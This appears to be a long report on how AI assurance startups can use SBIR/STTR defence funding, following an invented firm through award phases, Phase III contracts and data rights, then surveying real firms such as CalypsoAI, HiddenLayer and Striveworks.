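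Pellworth does not have that study, but it could do one in the first half of 2027 with its own staff and money. If a suitable topic closed in early July, it could apply then and start Phase II in early January 2028. It would have spent $1,080,000 by then, which is $217,000 less than the shortfall under the Phase I plan, even with no outside funding for the study. The saving comes from doing the study during months when a Phase I applicant is waiting.

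But self-funding would make Pellworth wait longer to find out whether the Air Force wants its tool. A Phase I applicant hears by April, after spending $270,000, while a self-funded study would bring the first answer in October, after $810,000. Self-funding makes sense if the study would also help sell the tool to companies. If only the Air Force would care about the results, Phase I is the safer choice despite the larger shortfall.

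Pellworth could also apply for Phase I in January and begin the study with its own money while it waits. If the Air Force turned it down in April, Pellworth would be three months closer to a D2P2 proposal. If it won, it would need to tell the contracting officer which tasks it had already finished, because it should not charge the government for them.

### When the AI changes before the work starts

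Pellworth's proposal will be a year old by the end of Phase I in January 2028. Phase II would run until July 2030, three and a half years after the January 2027 call closes. An AI developer that released a new model every four months would release three by the end of Phase I and ten by the end of Phase II.

This matters less to Pellworth than to some other assurance firms. Its Phase I study tests whether a proof method can handle a network the size of ResNet-18, and new chatbots don't affect the result. Quillon, the invented red-teaming firm, has more to lose, because an attack that works on a language model in January may fail by July if the developer has fixed the weakness. If Quillon's contract named that model, the firm could spend six months producing a report on a model that nobody used any more.

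Quillon's proposal could include a rule for choosing which models to test. For example, Quillon could promise to test the three most widely used models available to it on the day the contract starts, and to repeat the test on their replacements in month five. Switching models would then be part of the agreed work and would not require a contract change. Bowne likewise found that AI firms were less attracted to contracts with fixed requirements.

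Changing the models makes results harder to compare. Suppose Quillon's attacks succeed 30% of the time in month one and 10% in month five. The newer models may be safer, or Quillon may have run the second test differently. It can check by also running both tests on an open-weight model, whose files it can store and run unchanged. If the success rate on that model stays the same, the drop on the others probably reflects a change in the models.

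Quillon needs to leave room in its price too, because it has to quote before it knows what the later models will cost to run. It could set a minimum number of attacks per model and a fixed computing budget, then run as many extra attacks as the budget allows. With a minimum of 500 and a budget that would pay for 2,000 at current prices, Quillon could still finish the test if the cost per attack rose fourfold.

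## Getting from a prototype award to a paying customer

If everything runs on time, Pellworth's Phase II ends in July 2030 with a tool that government staff can use to test a counter-drone classifier. SBIR does not pay for the next step, so the money to buy the tool must come from other budgets, whose managers did not choose Pellworth. Officials and founders use the term "valley of death" for the period between finishing a prototype and finding a buyer with money set aside for it.

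### Why the money stops

The gap between Phase I and Phase II is smaller. The same agency usually pays for both from the same set-aside. GAO found that at DoD, specific-topic winners reach Phase II more often than open-topic winners. If the agency turns the firm down, another agency can fund the prototype with the first agency's permission, according to the National Academies.

After Phase II, the firm depends on a program office, the team that runs an acquisition program such as a counter-drone system. That office gets its money through the program objective memorandum, in which each military service sets out what it wants to spend over the next several years. The services start drafting it about two years before the money arrives and settle their requests roughly 15 months ahead, so a program manager who sees a good prototype may have no money to buy it.

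The table assumes that the services settle their requests each July for the fiscal year that starts in October of the following year. The cost is Pellworth's usual $90,000 a month.

| When the program office asks for money | When the money arrives | Wait after Phase II | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2029, halfway through Phase II | October 2030 | 3 months | $270,000 |
| July 2030, as Phase II ends | October 2031 | 15 months | $1,350,000 |
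| July 2031, after a year of trials | October 2032 | 27 months | $2,430,000 |

Pellworth therefore needs a convincing result by early 2029, well before the prototype is ready. Its plan has a stop-or-continue test in month 12 of Phase II, which it should run a few months earlier so that the program office can use the result in its request. The money may still come late, because Congress often passes the budget after the fiscal year has begun, and DoD usually cannot start new programs under the temporary funding laws that fill the gap.

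A buyer can move faster if its budget already covers testing or software. A $60,000 assessment may fit within that budget, whereas a $1 million licence probably needs a new funding request. Selling a few assessments during Phase II would bring in some income and give the program office a reason to ask for more.

Some technologies also need far more development than one award can fund. DoD measures maturity on a nine-step scale, from an idea to a product in successful use. The National Academies cite an estimate that moving even a component from step 3 to step 6 probably costs about $20 million and takes five years. A software testing tool should cost much less than a missile part, but it still has to work on military networks and with models that change.

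The National Academies point out that the valley of death also affects DoD's other research programs, including the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. In the 2026 act, Congress told DoD to consider promising SBIR projects when it draws up its budget, and to give small firms direct access to the offices that might buy from them. The act does not reserve any money for buying from these firms.

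### How a Phase III contract works

Phase III lets a willing buyer sign a contract quickly. The work must derive from, extend or complete an earlier SBIR or STTR project, and the money must come from outside the two programs.

**Linking the work to the earlier award.** The new work needs only to derive from, extend, or complete the earlier work. Adapting Pellworth's proof method to sonar classifiers would derive from it, adding fog and glare to the permitted image changes would extend it, and getting the tool through a military network's security approval would complete it. A contract to supply staff for general chatbot testing would probably not qualify, because Pellworth's award was for something else. The firm should write a one-page comparison that matches each task in the new contract to a result from the old one.

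A contracting officer at any federal agency can award a Phase III contract, even if a different agency paid for the research. For example, Homeland Security could buy Pellworth's tool based on an Air Force award. A subcontract from a prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract, can also count as Phase III. The firm remains eligible even if it has outgrown the 500-employee limit or been bought by another company.

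The buyer can award a Phase III contract without a new competition because the firm already competed for its earlier awards. Agencies normally have to announce a planned purchase at least 15 days before they invite offers, but SBA's *Policy Directives* exempt Phase III from that requirement. The contract can be of any size or length, can be awarded any time after the earlier award, and can follow Phase I directly. If a program office liked Pellworth's ResNet-18 results in January 2028 and had the money, it could pay for the prototype itself, and Pellworth would not have to wait for Phase II.

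A federal agency can pay for Phase III work with research, procurement or operating funds, depending on what it is buying. Private money also counts, so a sale to a company that makes drone detectors for airports is Phase III too.

The contracting officer may not know any of this. Under the 2026 act, the SBA has to arrange Phase III training for government buyers, and agencies have to develop model contracts and standard clauses on what a firm must show to qualify. Until those are in use, a firm should bring its earlier contract number, the one-page comparison and the relevant passage of the SBA's directive to the first meeting. Phase III permits a purchase but doesn't require one, so none of these will help if the office has no money.

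### What the government may do with the firm's data

A firm that shows its methods to a government customer might worry that the customer will pass them to a larger competitor. SBIR data rights limit such disclosure. They cover all recorded information, including software, that the firm creates under an award, except administrative and financial records. They also cover data it creates in Phase III.

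The protection lasts 20 years from the date of the contract, and the firm cannot extend it, according to the Department of Defense's *SBIR/STTR Regulatory Update Snapshot*. If Pellworth signs its Phase I contract in July 2027 and its Phase II contract in July 2028, the protection ends in July 2047 for Phase I and July 2048 for Phase II. Under the old rules, it lasted five years, but a firm could keep extending it by winning related contracts. DoD published the change in the Federal Register (2024).

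Under the SBA's directive, the government can use the data internally during the 20 years. It can run protected software on its own computers, modify it, and pass it to another agency after notifying the firm. It needs the firm's written permission to release the software for commercial, manufacturing or procurement purposes. It can show the software to a support contractor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, for example to evaluate it or fix a fault. A narrow exception covers needs such as emergency repairs.

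Once the protection ends, the government can let other companies use the data for government purposes, including competitive purchases, but not for their own commercial products. This should matter little to an AI assurance firm, since a tool for testing 2028 image classifiers is unlikely to be worth copying in 2048.

The firm has to mark the data it delivers, because *Rights in SBIR or STTR data*, part of DoD's contracting rules (DFARS), protects data that carry the SBIR/STTR data rights marking. The current rules also cover markings left off by accident, but it is safer to have the software add the notice to every file and report automatically. DoD also expects the firm to list in advance the data it will deliver with restrictions. Contracting officers cannot ask a firm to negotiate these rights away before the award, although they may consider how the restrictions would affect the government's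 plans.

### Test suites, evaluation code and model weights

The SBA's definitions predate most AI assurance products, and they fit some better than others.

| What Pellworth delivers | Likely category | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Code that searches for attacks and proves images safe | Computer software | The government may be able to copy it for internal use |
| Test images with their correct labels | Computer database | A developer who sees them can train a model to pass |
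| Weights of a model trained under the award | Unclear | The definitions do not mention weights |
| User manual | Probably outside the protection | It should not explain the algorithms |
| Report on a classifier's weaknesses | Technical data | The classifier's developer may need to see it |

Weights are hard to classify as either a database or software. They are numbers that a program reads, like a database, but the SBA's definition of software includes related material that would let someone recreate the program, and nobody can recreate a trained classifier without its weights. Both categories restrict disclosure, so Pellworth would have some protection either way. It should name the weights separately in its list of restricted data instead of leaving a contracting officer to decide how to classify them.

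The protection covers only what the firm creates under the award. Testing the Air Force's classifier does not make its weights Pellworth's data. Code that Pellworth wrote earlier with investors' money is not SBIR data either, but DoD's contract clause lets a firm deliver privately funded software under separate restrictions. Pellworth should keep a dated copy of its code from the day before the contract starts so it can show which parts were written before then.

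If Pellworth delivers a complete tool to one Air Force office, the government's right to use it internally may prevent the firm from charging every other office for a copy. DoD's clause calls these permissions "restricted rights", and the firm should read the exact wording in its contract before it plans to sell licences one office at a time. Support and new tests are a safer source of income, because customers will need both each time a classifier changes.

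Data rights can also hinder a sale. The 813 Panel (2018), a group of government and industry representatives that examined these rules, reported that agencies found it difficult to show SBIR data to prime contractors. The contractors needed the data to judge whether the technology would fit into a program of record, which is a military acquisition program with its own budget line. The problem is worse for an assurance firm, because its report is useful only if the people who build the AI system can act on it. Pellworth could give written permission to share the report with the classifier's developer while keeping the source code and test images restricted.

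Another reason some officials dislike SBIR data rights is that DoD wants technical data so it can maintain a system, connect it to others and invite rival bids. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told the National Academies that data rights are one factor in its choice between SBIR and an ordinary contract. It uses an ordinary contract when it wants to control the technology itself.

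If Pellworth becomes a subcontractor, it should make sure the main contract includes the SBIR data clause. *Technical Data and Associated Rights*, part of DoD's DFARS PGI guidance for contracting officers, gives the example of a small firm that won a Phase I award and later did Phase III work for a contractor with no SBIR history. The small firm keeps its SBIR data rights, and the main contract should have included the clause from the start or had it added later.

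### Awards that help firms across

The Air Force has two awards that add money after Phase II, the Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI) and the larger Strategic Funding Increase (STRATFI). The Strategic Breakthrough award, created in 2026, is open to other agencies as well. All three use SBIR or STTR money, so winning one does not mean the firm has found a paying customer. The amounts below are from AFWERX.

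| Award | SBIR or STTR money | Match | Maximum length | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACFI | $375,000 to $2 million | Equal to the award | 24 months | Current or recent Phase II, and no earlier TACFI or STRATFI for the same technology |
| STRATFI | $3 million to $15 million | $6 million to $45 million from government or private investment | 48 months | Same as TACFI |
| Strategic Breakthrough at DoD | Up to $30 million | Equal to the award, with at least 20% of the match from other DoD funds | 48 months | Successful Phase II, and a senior official's commitment to put the product in the budget plan |

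A TACFI award is about the right size for Pellworth. The 15-month wait in the earlier table would cost $1.35 million, which a $675,000 award and an equal match could cover. Pellworth should ask AFWERX whether income from commercial assessments counts towards the match. If only new investment or government money counts, Pellworth would need an investor or a program office to put in $675,000 before anyone had agreed to buy the tool.

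A STRATFI award needs much more matching money. The low and high ends of AFWERX's ranges imply a match of two to three dollars for every SBIR dollar, so even the smallest award would require about $6 million from others. That is probably out of reach for a company of Pellworth's size.

The Army has a similar award called Catalyst, worth up to $7 million. It depends on money from both an Army customer and an integrator, a larger company that builds the technology into a military system. The Navy offers firms with a current Phase II award an 11-month program of mentoring and introductions, but no extra money.

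### Matching a $10 million Strategic Breakthrough award

To get a $10 million award from DoD, the firm must find another $10 million. At least $2 million of that must be new DoD money from outside SBIR and STTR Phases I and II. A TACFI award would not count, but a Phase III contract could. The remaining $8 million can come from private investors, other federal funding or more DoD money.

Unlike the award, matching funds from investors dilute the existing owners' stakes. Suppose investors value the firm at $24 million before investing, and eligible Americans own 65% of it.

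| DoD's part of the match | Investors' part | Investors' new stake | Eligible Americans' stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $8 million | 25% | 49% |
| $5 million | $5 million | 17% | 54% |
| $10 million | None | 0% | 65% |

The firm in the first row could fail the ownership test even if it closed the investment only after the award, because the test also counts shares that investors have a right to buy.

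The law also requires the match to be new money that the firm obtains as a result of the award, so an $8 million investment from the previous year would not count. The firm therefore has to ask investors and the agency to commit at about the same time, perhaps with an investment agreement that takes effect only if the firm wins the award.

DoD's other conditions may be harder to meet than the match. An official with the rank of program acquisition executive or higher must commit to including the product in a program objective memorandum, and the product must meet a high-priority military need. The firm must therefore have already persuaded a senior buyer to plan a purchase. The award can pay for development during the two years or so before the purchase money arrives, but it does little for a firm that is still looking for a buyer. The agency has 90 days after receiving a proposal to complete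 the award.

### How many of these awards the law allows

The act does not specify how many Strategic Breakthrough awards an agency makes, but it limits how much the agency can spend on them. Published summaries differ on the limit. The Congressional Research Service puts it at 0.5% of an agency's SBIR funds, while Wiley Rein's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* puts it at 0.5% of the agency's extramural research and development budget.

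The U.S. Congress requires the money to come out of the SBIR set-aside and caps it at "0.50 percent of the extramural budget". Since the set-aside is 3.2% of that budget, an agency could spend up to about 16% of its SBIR money this way (0.5/3.2).

DoD's extramural budget can be estimated from its set-aside for both programs, which was nearly $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023 and should equal 3.65% of the total:

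extramural budget = $2.9 billion / 0.0365 = about $79 billion

The limit is then 0.5% of $79 billion, about $397 million a year, which would pay for 13 awards of $30 million or 39 of $10 million. With GAO's lower total for DoD's awards that year, $2.32 billion, the limit is about $318 million, enough for 10 awards of $30 million. Congress is unlikely to have meant 0.5% of SBIR funds, because DoD could then spend only about $13 million a year, less than half of one $30 million award.

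These awards come from the same funds as smaller ones, so one $30 million award uses as much money as 15 Phase II awards of $2 million each. Agencies don't have to make these larger awards, and their authority to make them expires on 30 September 2031.

### How to read the Air Force's success figures

AFWERX had 438 Phase III transitions worth $8.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to DVIDS. Most of them must have come from earlier years' awards, so dividing 438 by the number of new awards that year would not give a success rate.

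The 438 transitions were worth $8.1 billion in total, an average of $18.5 million each. A typical one was probably much smaller, since the National Academies found a median of about $1.5 million in public data on Phase III contracts from an earlier period. If 400 of the transitions were worth $1.5 million each, the other 38 would average almost $200 million. DVIDS does not say whether the $8.1 billion is money the government has committed or the most it could spend under the contracts. Many Phase III contracts pay for further research, so a transition does not always mean that the military has bought a finished product.

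AFWERX also reports that 84% of STRATFI companies and 69% of TACFI companies have reached Phase III. These rates are weak evidence that the awards helped, because the firms needed matching money to get them. A program office that has put millions of dollars into a project is already a likely buyer. Suppose that 100 firms have funding from such an office, and that 80 would reach Phase III without a STRATFI award. If all 100 received one and 84 reached Phase III, the awards would have helped only four more firms get there.

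Part of the rate may also simply reflect the match. When a government office adds non-SBIR money to continue an SBIR project, that money can meet the definition of Phase III. If AFWERX counts it, some firms would count as having transitioned as soon as they received the match. AFWERX could settle this by publishing how many firms won a further contract after the matched project ended, and how the firms that narrowly missed out on a match fared.

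The government's records are not good enough to verify these figures independently. GAO concluded in 2025 that Phase III data were not reliable enough to show whether open or specific topics lead to better commercial results. The federal contract database has an optional field for marking a contract as Phase III. It also leaves out Phase I and II awards that agencies made as grants or cooperative agreements. Firms have few obligations to report sales after an award ends.

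The National Academies found similar problems inside DoD, which has no central database connecting Phase I projects to later contracts. The officials who manage Phase III work usually have no connection to the SBIR office and no reason to label the contract as Phase III. Sales through prime contractors are especially hard to trace. These gaps mostly cause undercounting, so AFWERX's count of 438 could be too low. AFWERX and the Navy publish annual figures, but many smaller DoD programs don't have the staff to collect them.

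The 2026 act should improve the records by requiring contracting officers to state whether a contract or subcontract is Phase III and to give the number of the earlier award. Reported transitions may then rise simply because officials have started labelling them, so an increase in the next few years would not prove that more firms were finding customers.

### Who has a budget for assurance

Assurance firms face an extra difficulty because no single type of office is clearly responsible for paying for their work. The system under test has a budget, but testing may be a small item in it or missing entirely.

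**The program office** that is buying the AI system has the strongest reason to pay, because it must decide whether to accept each new version. It also has its own budget line. But it would buy only as much testing as its own system needs. If the counter-drone office ordered assessments of three new versions a year, Pellworth would earn $180,000 a year. Pellworth spends $1.08 million a year, so it would need six such customers to cover its costs, and it would have to persuade a different manager at each one. Pellworth could use the Phase III authority with all six.

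Military test organisations examine many systems, so they would get more use out of a general tool. Their independence also makes the results more credible. However, they often charge the program for a test, so the firm may have to persuade the testers to adopt the tool and the program office to pay for using it. A firm should ask early which of them buys test software and whether the testers can get the model's weights.

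**An office that supports AI across many programs**, such as the Army's Project Linchpin, would be a better customer for a general-purpose tool than either of the others. There are few such offices, though, so a firm that relies on one could lose its whole market in a reorganisation.

The contractor building the AI system may be the most realistic buyer. The National Academies found that small firms' technology usually reaches the military through larger contractors. A contractor can pay a subcontractor from money it already has, without waiting for a new budget line, and the subcontract can count as Phase III. But the contractor wants its system to do well. Pellworth could reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing with the program office on the images, permitted changes and pass mark before the test, and by sending the full report to both the program office and the contractor.

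The contractor also has little reason to pay for outside testing unless its customer demands it. The best time to fix this is before the program office signs the development contract. If the office requires an independent robustness report with every new version, each bidder has to include the cost in its price, and the program pays for assurance from the same budget as the AI system. Pellworth can suggest this requirement during Phase II, when it already meets regularly with the end user and can provide a sample of the report.

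## What happened to AI assurance firms that won awards

CalypsoAI, a Californian startup, did much of what the invented firm Pellworth plans to do. It won a small Air Force award to study how to test AI models, then a much larger one to build a tool for testing them. In 2025 it agreed to sell itself for $180 million, but by then it had a different product and different customers.

### CalypsoAI: from radar images to chatbots

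CalypsoAI started in 2018 and won its first two awards in late 2019. The Navy paid $149,855 for a five-month study of how to certify AI models before they go onto government networks, according to Inknowvation's *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI*. CalypsoAI aimed to determine whether a model does what its maker claims and how well it withstands attacks and ordinary errors.

CalypsoAI's first Air Force award, in December 2019, was worth $49,983. Under the plan reproduced in Inknowvation's *Secure AI*, the company would test models with and without access to their internals, check models from outside vendors, and use an automated attack generator to keep attacking models already in use. Phase II began eight months after Phase I and paid $3.25 million over 17 months, well above the Air Force's current ceiling of $2.1 million. CalypsoAI was to adapt its existing product, Vespr, to the Air Force's way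 of developing software and add reports on AI testing for senior leaders.

A second pair of Air Force awards paid $49,589 and $735,253, and ran until October 2023. Inknowvation's *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions* describes research on measuring the performance of models that interpret synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes. The user was the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which analyses foreign air and space threats. According to Intelligence Community News' *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC*, the center received more radar data than people could examine, and the project was to produce a standard way of developing and evaluating models to interpret it.

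CalypsoAI's five awards total $4.2 million and may have been a large part of its income at the time. The largest award alone paid about $2.3 million a year, and an undated company profile from Inknowvation puts CalypsoAI's revenue between $2.5 million and $5 million.

By September 2025, CalypsoAI was selling protection for language models. Its software used AI agents that sent malicious prompts to a company's application and changed tactics when blocked. It could also stop a bank's chatbot from disclosing credit card numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). The 2019 Air Force plan already included the idea of an automated attacker, but the radar work has no obvious place in the later product.

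The buyer, F5, makes software and equipment that protect and speed up companies' applications. CalypsoAI had raised $43.2 million from investors over three rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025). That is about ten times what it received from the SBIR program.

The SBIR money could still have been valuable to the founders. Suppose investors had supplied the same $4.2 million when the company was worth $20 million before the investment (an invented figure). They would have received 17% of the company, a stake worth $31 million at the sale price if later rounds had not diluted it. However, CalypsoAI had to spend the SBIR money on the government's projects.

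It is unclear whether the Air Force later bought Vespr. Inknowvation's pages cover SBIR and STTR awards, so an ordinary purchase would not appear there.

### HiddenLayer and Arize AI: awards alongside other money

HiddenLayer opened in March 2022 and 18 months later was on its second SBIR contract, a $1.25 million D2P2 award. At about the same time, it raised $50 million from investors, 40 times as much, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest funding. HiddenLayer won its $1.8 million STTR award in February 2024 for work on detecting and responding to attacks on AI systems. By then its investors included the venture arms of Microsoft, IBM and the defence contractor Booz Allen.

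In September 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that it had raised another $100 million. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the company would invest in securing AI coding agents while they run. HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars. Its largest customer groups were financial firms and large technology companies, but it also served defence and intelligence agencies.

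Defence work has influenced what HiddenLayer sells. Defence Industries' *HiddenLayer Selected as Awardee on $151B Missile Defense Agency SHIELD IDIQ* reports that one version of the company's platform runs on classified networks with no outside connection. The $151 billion in the title is the ceiling on total orders under an indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. Several companies compete for each order, so HiddenLayer may earn nothing from its place on the contract.

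Arize AI sells tools for building, evaluating and monitoring AI applications. In August 2025, AFWERX chose it for a direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract of about $1.2 million over 12 months, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract*. Arize was to automate prompt writing for NIPRGPT, the Air Force's prototype chatbot for sensitive but unclassified work, and score the chatbot's answers during use for quality, safety, efficiency and compliance. The project should have ended by about August 2026, but Arize announced it at the start, before there were results to report.

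Arize already had a military customer before SBIR brought it another. In April 2025, Latent AI (2025) announced that it was sharing a DoD procurement award with four other companies, including Arize and Fiddler. The award grew out of a Defense Innovation Unit project with the Navy that cut the time needed to update mine-detection models from months to days.

In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler, which records and explains the decisions of AI agents, for a reported $400 million. That is more than twice CalypsoAI's price and shows how much the commercial market now pays for this kind of product. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the $400 million figure and for the reported $95 million price of Dreadnode, which runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents.

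Robust Intelligence also had private funding before it entered the DoD market. By March 2022, when it announced a place on an Air Force contract with a $950 million ceiling (Robust Intelligence, 2022), it had raised $44 million and had PayPal and Expedia as customers. As with HiddenLayer's contract, all the companies on the contract shared the ceiling. Robust Intelligence may also have held SBIR awards, but it did not need one to enter that market. The network equipment maker Cisco bought the company in 2024.

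### Striveworks: a testing award beside much larger contracts

Striveworks, which sells a platform for building and running AI models, announced its Army Phase II award for AI testing in January 2026, about 22 months after the Army published the call and 14 months after the call closed. Striveworks didn't disclose the amount, but the call offered $2 million for D2P2. The company was to integrate a testing service into Army systems. The service compares models in real time, uses language models to speed up testing, and finds hidden weaknesses by analysing metadata (information about each input, such as when and where a camera took a picture). For example, metadata could reveal that a model with a good overall score does badly on pictures taken at dusk.

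The Army was already buying much more from Striveworks. In the same month, it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $70 million for licences to the company's main platform, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Striveworks' $9.75M Army Contract Is the Small Part of the $70M Play* (2026). In June, the Army placed a $3.99 million order for a prototype linked to its next command-and-control system. In October, it ordered another $9.75 million of work for a task force in Europe. Striveworks (2026) presented this as an extension of its partnership with the Army.

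The testing award is very unlikely to have led to the $70 million agreement, because Striveworks announced the award in the same month the Army signed the agreement. It is more plausible that the existing work helped the testing service. Striveworks' platform already supported the command-and-control program when the company won the testing award, which would have made its testing service easier to adopt. Assurance looks like one feature of a bigger product for Striveworks. That gives it an advantage over a firm like Pellworth, which has to persuade each program office to pay for testing separately.

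Striveworks has a conflict of interest if an Army unit uses its software both to build a model and to test it, because the company is then evaluating its own work. The conflict is smaller when the Army uses the software to compare models from other suppliers. Nexithon Technologies notes that neither the June nor the October award came with performance data, so outsiders cannot check how well the product works.

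### Research contractors and first studies

ObjectSecurity was an established government contractor before it took up AI assurance. In 2021, it won an Air Force Phase II award of about $1 million to build security into the development of AI systems. ObjectSecurity (2021) called itself "The Security Automation Company" and listed products for penetration testing, supply chains and access policies. By August 2025, it also sold FortiLayer, a platform that examines a neural network layer by layer for weaknesses and matches the evidence to published standards. The Air Force award may well have helped pay for FortiLayer, but the company has not linked the product to a particular contract.

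That month, ObjectSecurity (2025) announced a Phase I award from NIST to make language models easier to explain and moderate. NIST's *Phase I & Phase II Awards for Fiscal Year 2025* lists the award at $106,412. One of the project's methods involves "conductance", which in neural network research usually means the part of an input's effect that passes through a given unit in the network. If a phrase in a prompt raises the model's score for refusing by 10 points, and 7 of those points pass through one unit, that unit's conductance for the phrase is 7. A developer could check that unit first when the model refuses harmless requests.

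NSF award 2505703 funded a cloud platform that measures the robustness of AI models and retrains weak ones. The abstract, reproduced on FindGrants, does not name the company. The platform uses standard attacks when it has access to a model's internals and "manifold curvature estimation" when it does not. Realistic inputs, such as ordinary photographs, form a manifold, a small and curved part of all possible inputs. The company planned to estimate the curvature from inputs and outputs alone, presumably on the theory that sharp bends mark places where a small change could flip the answer. That would suit customers who can't get a model's weights, but the estimate is weaker evidence than Pellworth's proofs because it does not rule out a small change that flips the label.

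ResilienX, which monitors AI models on drones, won its Phase I award on 30 June 2026, so it is too early to judge the outcome. Its platform also explains each doubtful result to the operator in plain language, according to Unmanned Systems Technology. Orlando-based Nighthawk Cyber announced a similar-sounding Air Force Phase I award in January 2026, for software that detects when an AI system drifts from its task. UCF Business Incubation Program (2026), which supports the company, gave no technical results.

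Some projects have a Phase I award but no recorded Phase II. One used Imandra, a tool for mathematical reasoning about software, to verify machine learning models, according to Inknowvation. It is the real project closest to Pellworth's. The missing Phase II does not prove that the method failed. CalypsoAI's Navy award has no recorded Phase II either, but the Air Force soon paid the company $3.25 million for closely related work.

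### How the firms compare

| Firm | SBIR and STTR awards | Private investment | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | $4.2 million, 2019–2023 | $43.2 million | Agreed sale to F5 for $180 million in 2025 |
| HiddenLayer | $3.05 million in two awards, plus an earlier one | $150 million in two rounds | Independent, with revenue in the tens of millions |
| Striveworks | Army Phase II, amount not announced | – | Army agreement worth up to $70 million |
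| Arize AI | About $1.2 million, 2025 | – | Twelve-month project due to end by August 2026 |
| ObjectSecurity | About $1.1 million for AI assurance, 2021 and 2025 | – | Sells an AI assurance platform |
| ResilienX | Phase I, amount not announced | – | In or just past Phase I |
| Latent AI | $1.3 million from the Air Force, plus Army awards | – | Shares a DoD procurement award |
| Robust Intelligence | None confirmed | $44 million by March 2022 | Bought by Cisco in 2024 |

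A dash means that the private investment is not established, not that there was none.

Latent AI is in the table because its awards show how easily a search can mislead. The company makes AI models run efficiently on small devices. Its $1,249,987 Air Force Phase II award was for assessing battle damage with drones, according to HigherGov's *FA864925P0010*, which is a use of AI rather than a test of it. Its Army work is closer to assurance. It won in the same competition as Striveworks, promising a secure process for updating models and features to protect sensitive data. It had already won a D2P2 contract through an earlier Army competition. The 15 winners of that competition each received $40,000 and could seek up to $2 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy*.

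None of the firms that later had a substantial business depended on SBIR alone. CalypsoAI and HiddenLayer both won awards within two years of starting, but raised much more from investors than from the awards. ObjectSecurity had a long record of government work, and Arize and Striveworks were already working with DoD.

**Phase III.** No firm in the table has a confirmed Phase III contract for AI assurance. Striveworks is the most likely to have one, because the Army has kept buying from it. Readers can look up its $70 million agreement in federal contract data under the number W56KGU26DA001. The data include a field for the SBIR phase, which lists Latent AI's drone contract as Phase II, for example. But officials have often left this field blank, so a blank would not rule out Phase III.

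CalypsoAI twice went from the start of Phase I to the start of Phase II in about eight months. Latent AI took a year. HigherGov's *FA864924P0184* dates Latent AI's $74,938 Phase I to December 2023, and its Phase II began in December 2024. Pellworth's plan also allows a year, which is realistic, though a little slower than CalypsoAI's pace. CalypsoAI announced its sale almost six years after its first award and nearly two years after its last listed SBIR project ended.

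The table makes the route look better than it is, because most of these firms had money, customers and someone to write announcements, which helped them do well and also made them easy to find. Suppose that 50 assurance firms won awards and 10 of them built a good business. If all 10 issued press releases but only 5 of the other 40 left a visible trace, two-thirds of the firms that anyone could find would be successes, compared with one-fifth of all 50.

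Award databases are less selective than press releases, but their entries can be inconsistent or hard to match to a company. Inknowvation's *Software platform for testing AI models in real-world defense environments* covers a $74,895 Air Force Phase I award to Enabled Intelligence. The entry lists the award under 2023 but shows the work as complete in October 2022, and it gives "2023" as the contract number. CalypsoAI did its radar project through a business called Future Tense LLC, so a search for its own name could miss the award.

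Keyword searches can miss relevant awards and return irrelevant ones. CalypsoAI's largest project was called "Secure AI", which contains neither "assurance" nor "testing". In fiscal 2025, NIST gave ObjectSecurity $399,909 for an "Operational technology artificial intelligence" compliance tool, but the tool rates the cybersecurity of hardware and software manufacturers, so it has little to do with whether AI models behave as required.

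### What kinds of assurance the money bought

NIST publishes a complete list of its awards, which gives a better idea of how rare this work is, even at an agency that writes guidance on AI risk. It made 26 awards in fiscal 2025, worth about $5.0 million. Two of them, worth $206,328 in total, or 4% of the money, were for assuring AI models. One was ObjectSecurity's language-model project. The other went to AIVault, which planned to remove hidden triggers from a generative model by altering its parameters directly, without retraining it.

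The awards across all agencies fall into a few groups. The amounts below include only awards with a known value, so they show roughly where the money went but not total government spending.

| Kind of assurance | Examples | Known value |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before use | CalypsoAI, Enabled Intelligence, NSF award 2505703, Striveworks | Up to $4.6 million, without Striveworks |
| Protecting models against attack | HiddenLayer, ObjectSecurity (2021), EDAptive Computing, AIVault | About $5.1 million |
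| Evaluating and explaining language models | Arize AI, ObjectSecurity (2025) | About $1.3 million |
| Monitoring models in use | ResilienX, Nighthawk Cyber | Not announced |
| Testing frontier models for misaligned behaviour | None of these awards | None |

The categories overlap, since CalypsoAI tested models partly by attacking them, but most of the known money went to testing and security. EDAptive Computing is in the security group because of its work on a framework covering secured and assured machine learning. According to Inknowvation's *SEAMLESS*, a $999,855 D2P2 award that began in December 2021 funded the framework.

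AIVault wants to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when they appear in its input. An earlier NSF Phase I award, number 2132294, was for a method of certifying that a model is safe from backdoors, according to NSF. An owner who can change a model's parameters may want to remove a backdoor, while a regulated buyer may need a certificate.

Language models have become more prominent in these awards since 2025. CalypsoAI did most of its Air Force work before companies widely used chatbots, and the only type of data named in that work was radar. Arize's award was for a chatbot that Air Force staff could already use. Intelligence Community News' *Protopia AI earns SBIR direct to Phase II contract* describes another 2025 award, worth $1.25 million, for protecting Air Force code when programmers send it to a language model. Protopia protects the data rather than the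 model's behaviour, so its work is related to assurance but is not assurance itself.

Almost none of the work funded by the awards described here deals with misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, for instance by deceiving a tester or working around human oversight. None of these awards paid a firm to look for such behaviour in the most capable models. Nighthawk's drift detector comes closest, since it is meant to keep an AI system on its task, but losing track of a task is a simpler failure than hiding something from the people in charge.

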